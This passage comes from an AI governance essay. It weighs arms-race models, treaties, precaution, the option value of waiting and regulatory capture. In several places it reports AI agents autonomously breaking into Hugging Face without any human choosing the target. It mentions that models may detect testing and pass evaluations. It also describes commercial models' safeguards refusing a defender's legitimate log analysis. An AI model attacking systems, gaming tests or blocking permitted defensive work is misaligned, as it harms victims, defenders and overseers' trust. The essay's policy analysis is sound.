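| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The danger increases with the number of teams, the hostility between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about who is ahead. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead, but a team that doesn't know its position has no such reason to cut them.

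These percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out most of what diplomacy involves. Teams choose once and cannot watch one another, respond or make a deal, and the first AI built determines the whole outcome. At full hostility, a disaster is also no worse for a team than a rival's victory, which makes taking risks look more attractive than it would to a government that feared extinction.

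When competitors can respond to one another, information about each other's progress can make them safer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high, and in between either outcome is possible. Pacing becomes harder to sustain when a company can hide its newest models, because it can build a long lead before its rival notices.

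So secrecy is safer in the older model but more dangerous in the newer one. The newer one better fits American and Chinese developers, who release AI models every few weeks and follow each other's progress. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that there are only two companies and that their spending on safety research does not affect its speed. They also count only lost profits, so a company that cared about harm to the public would have more reason to slow down than their model implies.

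*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose the states are equally strong, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability largely decide who wins. By the paper's formulas, racing is the only stable outcome if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced, because in this model a second racer adds to the danger.

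These thresholds depend heavily on the 15 per cent figure, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers. At 5 per cent, a catastrophe would have to be about 2.9 times as bad as victory is good for mutual restraint to be stable. The model also has a worrying result for a leading country: when one state is well ahead, it may pause out of caution while the weaker state keeps racing to use the chance to catch up. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

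Uncertainty can make states more or less willing to cooperate. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states are more willing to pause when they are unsure who would win. But in experiments on climate cooperation, people contributed much less to preventing a catastrophe when they did not know how close it was. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies these experiments to AI. Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become uncontrollable, so states may well hesitate too.

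### Why some global problems are easier than others

The economist Scott Barrett studied why countries eradicated smallpox but have struggled to slow climate change. His account, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), is about public goods. These benefit everyone, including those who did not pay, so each country is tempted to let others pay. A national government can overcome that temptation at home by collecting taxes, but nobody can tax countries.

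How serious the problem is depends partly on how countries' efforts combine. The last column of the table extends Barrett's categories to AI.

| What determines the result | Barrett's example | A similar case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | Inventing a polio vaccine | Finding a way to train agents that do not cheat |
| The sum of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Securing the computers that attackers could hijack |
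| The weakest effort | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model off the internet |

A country will often pay for a best-effort good alone if its own benefit exceeds the cost. The United States gained enough from polio vaccines to justify developing them, and the rest of the world then used them. Similarly, a fix to PHP protects servers in Nairobi as well as New York. Safety research can also be useful abroad without a treaty, as long as the researchers publish their results.

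A weakest-effort good can fail because of a single country, but smallpox shows that success is possible. Eradication cost about $100 million over roughly ten years and brought benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Every country wanted the disease gone, and none gained a military advantage from keeping it. The main obstacle was that some countries were too poor to do their part, and foreign money and experts could help with that. Similar help would work for a government that wants to secure its AI companies but lacks the skills. It would not work for a government that sees a powerful model as a weapon or a source of national pride.

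An agreement has to change the incentives of countries that prefer to stay out. The Montreal Protocol, which is eliminating almost 100 chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join and compensated poorer countries for the cost of complying. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable incentives, and the United States never ratified it. Barrett (2016) concluded in *The Paris Agreement* that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, and that negotiators should design treaties accordingly.

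Barrett also found that small groups cooperate more easily. Punishing a country that cheats usually hurts the punishers too, so a threat is believable only if carrying it out leaves them better off than doing nothing. Two states can simply agree that if one resumes racing, the other will too. That favours an arrangement between the United States and China. But Barrett's framework fits AI imperfectly, because the leading country benefits partly from others falling behind, so a lead in AI is not a public good.

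### Can national action be enough?

A government with a large market may be able to set rules for companies everywhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's success in spreading its product standards. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes two ways this can happen. Companies can apply European standards to everything they sell so that one product suits every market, and other governments can copy the rules into their own law.

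Some evidence suggests this is happening with the EU's AI Act. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that 47 per cent of those mentioning the Act in their public disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation described the effect as visible but not yet broad, and mentioning the Act doesn't show that a company has changed its models because of it. However, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) thinks EU rules could lead to worldwide changes in models, and cites Anthropic as a company where this has already happened.

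Companies can also comply with a rule only in Europe. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to earlier European laws by redesigning only the services they offer there. This weakens the argument in El Cronista that high training costs will push companies to follow the strictest standard everywhere. The argument holds for rules about training, because a company would have to pay for a second training run to avoid following them elsewhere. But switching on a filter only for users in France costs very little.

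Rules that apply only to products for sale also fail to cover what companies do internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that was never for sale, so even the strictest European sales rules would not have applied to it. A developer that gives its weights away and has no business in Europe has even less to lose by ignoring European law.

A leading country can also build its own expertise, as the United States government recommends. This works well for a country with frontier developers on its territory. Without any other government's consent, American law could require developers to submit to outside testing, isolate their agents better and report break-ins quickly, and foreigners would be safer as a result. Britain and Australia can hire equally good experts, but they cannot order an American company to open its records in California.

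Even the leading country can do little on its own to stop a dangerous AI ability from spreading, because one lax country can undo everyone else's work. If the United States kept every American model with dangerous hacking skills from the public, open-weight models from China would probably catch up within months, and a single release would be enough to spread those skills worldwide. National action works well for finding flaws, supervising local companies and producing safety research, all of which help even if some countries do nothing.

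### What cyber treaties leave out

States have cooperated against cybercrime for decades. The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001 with about 80 members, requires members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers and to help one another's investigators. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point that foreign police can ask to preserve evidence before someone deletes it. The United States is a member, but Russia and China are not.

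Both did sign the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It covers much of the same ground and could bring in countries that distrust a European treaty, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It cannot force a government to hand over its own hackers.

In 2015, UN members endorsed 11 voluntary norms for governments' own behaviour, including that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for attacks. Countries have followed these norms unevenly and rarely faced consequences for breaking them, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*. The article also reports that a UN working group agreed in 2025 that AI had made attacks easier to carry out, and argues that the existing norms can cover AI because they deal with behaviour and intent, whatever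 the technology.

Existing law covers most attacks that involve AI. A thief who uses a chatbot to write an exploit breaks the same law as one who writes it by hand. But the July attack on Hugging Face had no human attacker. The Budapest Convention requires countries to outlaw intentional break-ins, and its rules on companies apply only when a person who runs the company or works under its authority commits a crime. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, so the convention does not fit. The UN norm that governments should not knowingly let their territory be used for cyberattacks does not fit either, because a government cannot knowingly permit an attack that the company itself has not noticed. Victims may be able to sue for negligence, but negligence laws differ from country to country.

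Another legal gap involves open-weight models. The Budapest Convention restricts the supply of programs designed mainly for crime, if the supplier intends them to be used that way. A general-purpose model that can both repair and attack software does not fit that description, even if criminals find it more useful than any tool the treaty bans.

AI also leaves less time for people to make decisions. Formal requests for evidence from another country often take months, while the Hugging Face attack lasted five days. Some governments may respond by letting AI systems strike back automatically. The article on the UN's role warns that this could remove human judgement from decisions that need it. Attackers can also route an attack through computers in a third country, so an automatic response could hit an uninvolved state.

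None of these instruments obliges a company or its government to warn a foreign victim of an AI agent. Australia learned about the Medicare breach because OpenAI chose to send an email. Public health once had a similar gap. When SARS broke out in China in 2002, the authorities kept it secret. Barrett points out that they had no legal duty to report it, because the international rules covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments later extended the rules to any outbreak that might become an international emergency, but there is still no such duty to report AI incidents.

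## Should governments act before the evidence is clear?

Whether governments should act early depends on the measure as well as the danger. Weak evidence can justify a rule that imposes little burden and produces information, such as compulsory incident reporting. A burdensome and lasting rule, such as a limit on developing frontier models, needs stronger evidence, unless waiting would probably make it too late to prevent a disaster.

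### Why the evidence comes late

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is the evidence dilemma, which Bengio and colleagues trace to four causes:

- **Gaps in the science:** Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, or guarantee that it will not do something harmful.
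- **Private information:** Companies know much more about their models than governments do, and often have commercial reasons not to share it.
- **Market failures:** A company that spends longer on safety may fall behind its rivals, while other people bear much of the harm if a model goes wrong.
- **Slow institutions:** AI changes faster than governments can adapt their rules.

More research would mainly help with the first cause. Companies already hold some of the missing evidence, as OpenAI's late disclosures about its agents showed.

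The UN panel published its report in time for a conference of governments in Geneva in July. Its members include American, Chinese and Russian experts, who do not represent their governments. The panel's mandate is to describe the evidence without prescribing policy, so Guterres was drawing his own conclusion when he told governments not to wait.

The panel chiefly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. In the full report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also explains why those abilities are getting harder to measure. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. They also score almost full marks on a growing number of tests, so these tests cannot distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.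 Researchers also have few good methods for assessing agents that carry out long tasks unsupervised.

The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Researchers can build tests in which models carry out realistic tasks, develop ways to examine how models work internally, and keep monitoring models after release. But any assessment of AI goes out of date quickly. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in 15 days after the panel's report came out.

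### The precautionary principle

Environmental policy faced a similar problem decades earlier. In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted a declaration that contains the best-known version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is milder than people often assume, because it doesn't require governments to ban anything and covers only measures that are worth their cost.

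Stricter versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that such a rule gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from unknown side effects, but other patients may die of the disease the drug would have cured. The strict principle therefore forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice vivid or unfamiliar risks and overlook the rest. Similarly, slowing AI down could prevent an accident but also delay a medical discovery. Sunstein later defended narrower forms of precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harm.

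Some people argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes may be enormous either way. They add that restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states continued the research. That is a good argument against acting alone, but it also gives democracies a reason to seek a joint agreement. Winter and Bullock do not draw this conclusion, and they think a treaty banning frontier development would be bad policy with no realistic chance of adoption soon.

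Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. They base this duty on both the precautionary principle, which they say has become a general principle of international law covering threats to human existence, and human rights law, which obliges states to take active steps to protect life.

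The claim about the precautionary principle is the weaker part of this argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, and international courts have mostly avoided ruling that it binds every state. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, and no international court could make either China or the United States regulate its AI companies. Even a state that accepted the duty might decide that testing and incident reports were enough to fulfil it.

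### What a government gains by waiting

Economists compare acting now with acting later more exactly by including the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping the chance to use information that arrives later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, showed that ordinary calculations leave out the loss of this chance when a decision is irreversible.

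*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives the example of a forest that a government can keep or clear for farming. Keeping it permanently is worth 320 if the forest turns out to contain valuable genetic material and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way.

If the two cases are equally likely, a permanent promise to keep the forest is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the government can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. Clearing the forest today is therefore worthwhile only if it brings more than 230. A government that ignored the option of waiting would clear it for anything above 190.

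This reasoning favours delay only if the government learns something in the meantime and the delay does no permanent damage. In the forest example, only clearing is irreversible. With climate change, as the OECD points out, acting and waiting can both be irreversible. A government cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions or undo the warming that happens while it waits. AI is more like climate change than the forest example, since creating a licensing authority and allowing the release of an open-weight model are both hard or impossible to undo.

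Delay can also make a remedy useless. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which border closures work best early, when officials know least. Suppose 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every three days. Health workers might be able to trace the contacts of 100 people, but after three weeks there would be 12,800. Officials would know far more about the disease by then, but tracing would be much harder. Some AI harms, such as a swarm of agents taking over computers, could spread this way, but a slow decline in hiring does not.

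### A worked example

A simple calculation combines these arguments. Suppose a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and, if real, would do 100 units of harm. The government can prevent all the harm by spending 2 units, now or later. If it waits, it will learn for certain whether the danger is real, but there is a probability q that a real danger will be irreversible by then.

Acting now costs 2, while never acting costs 10 on average. A government that waits has a nine-in-ten chance of finding no danger and paying nothing. If the danger is real, the government pays 2 if there is still time and loses 100 if there is not. On average, waiting costs

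0.1 × [2 × (1 − q) + 100 × q] = 0.2 + 9.8q

This is less than 2 only if q is below about 18 per cent.

The government could also spend 0.3 on gathering evidence while it waits, for example through compulsory incident reporting. If earlier warnings halve q, the total cost is 0.5 + 4.9q, which is the lowest of any option when q is between about 6 and 31 per cent.

| q | Wait | Wait and seek evidence | Act now | Cheapest |
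|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 | Wait |
| 10% | 1.18 | 0.99 | 2 | Seek evidence |
| 20% | 2.16 | 1.48 | 2 | Seek evidence |
| 40% | 4.12 | 2.46 | 2 | Act now |

All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. Each row below changes one assumption. Seeking evidence is the best option between the two percentages in each row.

| Assumption | Just wait if q is below | Act now if q is above |
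|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6% | 31% |
| The danger is 5% likely | 12% | 65% |
| The danger is 20% likely | 3% | 13% |
| Acting costs 5 | 6% | 88% |
| Acting costs 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| The harm would be 1,000 | 0.6% | 3% |
| Acting prevents only half the harm | 13% | 63% |

If acting costs only 0.5, seeking evidence first is never the best choice, because the government can simply fix the problem. If acting costs 5, seeking evidence is best over most of the range.

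The case for acting now is also stronger if the measure can be reversed. If the government could recover 1.5 of the 2 after learning that there was no danger, acting now would cost 0.65 on average and would be the best choice whenever q was above about 5 per cent.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that the government always learns the truth. If the government learned nothing, it would face the same decision later with less chance of success, so waiting could never be better than acting now. The example also somewhat favors the evidence-seeking measure. With a burden of 0.3, the measure is not the best choice at any value of q unless it reduces q by more than a sixth, and reports that nobody reads would not reduce q that much.

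The 10 per cent is the hardest number to estimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, without past cases, such estimates are not meaningful for highly advanced AI. A government can partly avoid the problem by asking what probability would change its decision. If q is 50 per cent, acting now is better than plain waiting whenever the danger is more than about 4 per cent likely. Officials then only have to judge whether the probability is above or below that level. Even this is difficult for an AI catastrophe, because published estimates differ so widely.

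Waiting is riskier when action requires an international agreement, because agreements take time to negotiate. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a real danger becomes irreversible. If the evidence takes two years to arrive and a treaty takes five more, then q, the chance that the danger becomes irreversible before the treaty takes effect, is about 30 per cent, and acting now is better than waiting without preparing. If states have already drafted the treaty and need only one year after the evidence arrives to bring it into force, q is about 14 per cent and waiting is better. Drafting a treaty early can therefore make it safer to delay the decision to bring it into force.

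Winter and Bullock recommend something similar for national governments. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to recruit experts, set up secure testing and create flexible legal powers, all of which take years. They would spend almost unlimited money on this, because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost if AI proves as important as the industrial revolution. But they assume that such AI could arrive within ten years, and a reader who doubts this would want to limit the spending. In the treaty example, preparation is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.4, since otherwise acting at once would be cheaper.

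### How quickly should a risky technology spread?

A government can also allow a new technology in some industries before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some of the industries using it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so a slow start lets society learn while few industries are exposed.

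In the model, an industry should switch when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss if it is trapped

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with μ at 20 per cent, λ at 5 per cent and η at 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives a first-year risk of 0.5 per cent. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent.

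Even this small yearly risk justifies a slow start, because the loss would be so large. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the best path takes about 40 years to bring the new one to every industry. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, it takes almost 60 years, because the model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

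The extra delay applies to the dangerous industries. Under the paper's formula, the safest industries would adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower-growing one. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it faster.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they count only the harm that falls on them. A separate tax for each industry could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the dangers. The government could also let low-risk industries use the technology freely and keep it out of high-risk ones until it has a longer safety record. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation.

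Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 per cent starting risk by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts, and they stress that nobody knows the true values, so the decades in this example are not a timetable for AI. They also assume that society learns equally fast however few industries use the technology. If people discover AI's faults by using it, trying it early in a few places is worth more than the model implies.

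The model also includes only one government and no foreign rivals. It concerns where people use a technology, not whether companies should develop it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an AI model that no industry had adopted. The results therefore support keeping AI agents out of power stations for now much more strongly than they support pausing training.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend regulating each AI product in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the product can go straight to the public or needs a supervised trial. After a trial, it uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. Taxing harm is not enough in their model, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes. A developer that wrongly thinks its product is safe expects to pay little tax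 and releases it.

### Does the evidence have to come first?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors called for AI policy based on evidence. They argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. They particularly wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. For example, a chatbot adds little risk if it gives a criminal instructions that a search engine would also have found.

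Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a government demanding evidence before making any rules may never get it. AI companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to produce more. Lawyers advise them to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because the documents can be used against them in court. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. The paper also points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research in order to delay regulation.

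Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is the first kind, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is the second. If scientists know little about an ingredient, that may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label. They list 15 measures for AI that work like the label, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the European Union had enacted a duty to report incidents as of February 2025. Others have since developed reporting rules, according to Bengio and colleagues, but it is too early to know how useful the reports will be.

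The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group also called for testing, monitoring and incident reporting, and has since recommended that governments require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Casper's group accepts that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do. Bommasani and Casper worked together on the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

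Their remaining disagreement is partly about trust. Casper and colleagues complained that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had not listed their ties to AI companies, which the group has disclosed in later work. An interest in delay is a good reason to ask whether people who call for more evidence also support the rules that would produce it, though it does not make their argument wrong.

Rules that produce evidence have drawbacks too, since outside testers may see trade secrets and small companies may struggle with the paperwork. They can also lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is what evidence-based policy is meant to allow. But their argument does not cover the licensing that Bengio wants. A licensing authority can stop a company from building or selling a model, and Bommasani's group demands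 strong evidence for such heavy commitments.

Governments could also agree in advance what evidence would trigger which response. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree about what to do if it does. But Kolt and colleagues found that prominent AI frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, include ways to update their rules but do not specify what information should lead to a change.

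### How this applies to the three concerns

A government that waited for a case of permanent loss of control would be too late to reverse it. It has to learn from smaller failures such as the July attack, which makes incident reports and independent tests especially valuable. Limits on development are harder to judge. The possible harm is enormous, which favours acting early even if q is small. But nobody can show that the danger is 10 per cent likely rather than 0.1 per cent, and limits that a rival ignores may prevent little of the harm. Governments may also learn less by waiting than the worked example assumes, because a dangerous model can pass tests if it detects that it is being tested.

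Governments can learn from most cyberattacks and respond in time, because owners can usually restore their systems and developers can fix the flaw before the next attack. Better security is also worth paying for even if AI adds little to the danger, so governments need not work out AI's exact share of the damage first. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, it is practically certain to be too late for any plan that depends on keeping the model from them. Testing therefore has to happen before release, in the months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

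Governments usually have time to measure job losses before they act. Unemployment shows up in monthly statistics, and governments can extend benefits after it rises. AI's effects on jobs also seem to differ between countries. The UN panel cited Danish data that showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, so an international rule based on American experience might not suit Denmark.

Some of the harm to workers lasts, since people who start their careers in a weak job market often earn less for years. Laws that automatically extend benefits if job losses rise would avoid part of the dilemma, because governments would pay only if that happened. Hiring subsidies for beginners could also start automatically, for example after a sustained fall in the share of young people finding work.

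## What could early regulation get wrong?

The case for acting early depends on governments choosing sensible measures. The strongest argument against it is that rules written now would probably make matters worse, even if AI is dangerous and there is already good evidence of that. They might cover the wrong systems, delay useful inventions, protect the largest companies, give officials too much power, or slow down careful countries while others carried on.

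### Rules that go out of date

Lawmakers have to define which AI systems a rule covers, and many use the amount of computing that went into training a model because it is easy to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that such a rule can become outdated because an AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Two companies could therefore build very different systems on the same model. They also expect regulators to struggle to keep the definition up to date.

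Suppose a rule covers every model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. If training a model with dangerous hacking skills takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations this year, training an equally skilled model next year would take about 0.7 × 10²⁵. The rule would not cover next year's model, but would still burden harmless models above the limit.

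Anthropic tried to address this in a framework it published in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would regulate only developers that pass the 10²⁵ limit and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually switch to measuring what models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large developers themselves, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Such a rule would have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

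Another answer is to accept that the first rules will be rough. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends releasing safety practices early and then improving them, as companies do with software. That works well for a company's own policy, which managers can rewrite in a week. A law is harder to revise, and a treaty that every member must agree to change is harder still.

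But negotiators can make a treaty easier to update. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without ratifying a new agreement. An AI treaty could state its purpose in the main text and leave technical limits to an annex. National legislators can also give a law an expiry date, so a bad rule lapses unless they vote to keep it. The objection therefore applies mainly to fixed technical limits and permanent agencies, and is a weak reason to reject a three-year duty to report incidents.

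### What delay would cost

If an AI-designed drug would save 100,000 lives a year, a regulation that delayed it by three months would lead to 25,000 deaths. The people who died would probably never know that the regulation had contributed, so politicians may give their deaths less weight than deaths from an AI accident.

Delays can also add up. In November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help develop the next one. Suppose a new generation of models appears every year and adds 0.5 per cent to American output, or about $150 billion a year. Delaying one generation by three months would cost about $38 billion, which would be worth paying if it reduced the chance of a $4 trillion disaster by one percentage point. But if every generation took three months longer, after four generations the economy would be a year behind and losing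 $150 billion annually. The real cost could be lower, because researchers would continue other work while they waited.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI's effects are limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what the models can do. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Finding the next drug three months later may make little difference to patients if other drugs are already waiting for trials, but without such a queue, patients would get the drug three months later.

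Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask whether drug testing could be faster. They also criticise protecting existing practices for their own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If they are right about what limits AI's effects, restricting the use of existing AI in hospitals or cars could harm the public more than modestly delaying the training of new models.

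### What earlier regulation did to innovation

Economists have measured some large effects of regulation on innovation. In 1962 the United States began requiring drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. But Britain's drug industry also became less productive, so the American law was probably not the only cause.

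Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store around the time the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour rules that apply to firms with 50 or more employees. Firms just below that size were less likely to innovate, apparently to avoid reaching the threshold, and the researchers estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by 5 to 6 per cent.

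These results show that regulation can suppress innovation, but they are a poor guide to how much AI rules would do so. The European privacy law affected hobbyists and small firms, who might abandon an app over a lawyer's bill. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model is unlikely to abandon it over an audit. The French result may be more relevant, since a $500 million revenue threshold would give a company earning $480 million a reason not to grow past it. The drug law most resembles licensing, because it barred companies from selling a product until officials approved it.

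Counts of the drugs and apps lost to regulation also leave out any harm that the rules prevented. For AI, that harm could be much larger than the value of the lost products, or it could be zero, and studies of other industries cannot show which.

### Rules that shut out competitors

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled who could fly each airline route in the United States and never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

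David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Amodei of seeking the same protection. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were already the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting an exemption from competition law to form a cartel. After Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November, Sacks objected that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). A $5 million audit would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $10 million.

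Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt the smaller company from the audit. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. Exempting small developers protects competition but leaves a gap in safety, which will grow if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Sacks would rely more on product liability, which makes companies pay for the damage their products cause. The Townhall column adds that liability costs a company more when its product does more harm, while an audit costs about the same however safe the product is. Amodei's November plan would keep companies liable even if they follow the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Liability alone would be a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because no company can pay more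 than it owns.

Anthropic has partly followed Sacks's advice to slow down by itself, postponing the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that slows down cannot make its competitors do the same, and an agreement among them might break competition law. That is a good argument for government involvement, though it doesn't show that the companies should design the rules.

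The dispute over Anthropic's draft law shows the danger more clearly. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

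Amodei's November plan is stricter on two of these points. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and states could pass tougher laws. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei calls his proposals a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state law.

Critics of the leaked bill feared rules that were too light, while Sacks fears rules too heavy for small companies. A large company could benefit from either, because weak national rules can replace stricter state ones and heavy rules can burden its smaller competitors. Regulatory capture is therefore a strong objection to letting AI companies draft the law or choose their own evaluators. It is a weaker objection to regulation in general, because a rule can benefit a large company and still protect the public. For example, safety inspections protect passengers and also benefit airlines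 by increasing passengers' trust.

### How restrictions affected Hugging Face

AI companies' own restrictions have already hindered a defender. During the July attack, Hugging Face staff needed to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to leading models through commercial services, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

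Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, so the stolen passwords in the log never left its systems. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the unequal distribution of powerful AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). He meant both the gap between attackers and defenders and the gap between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

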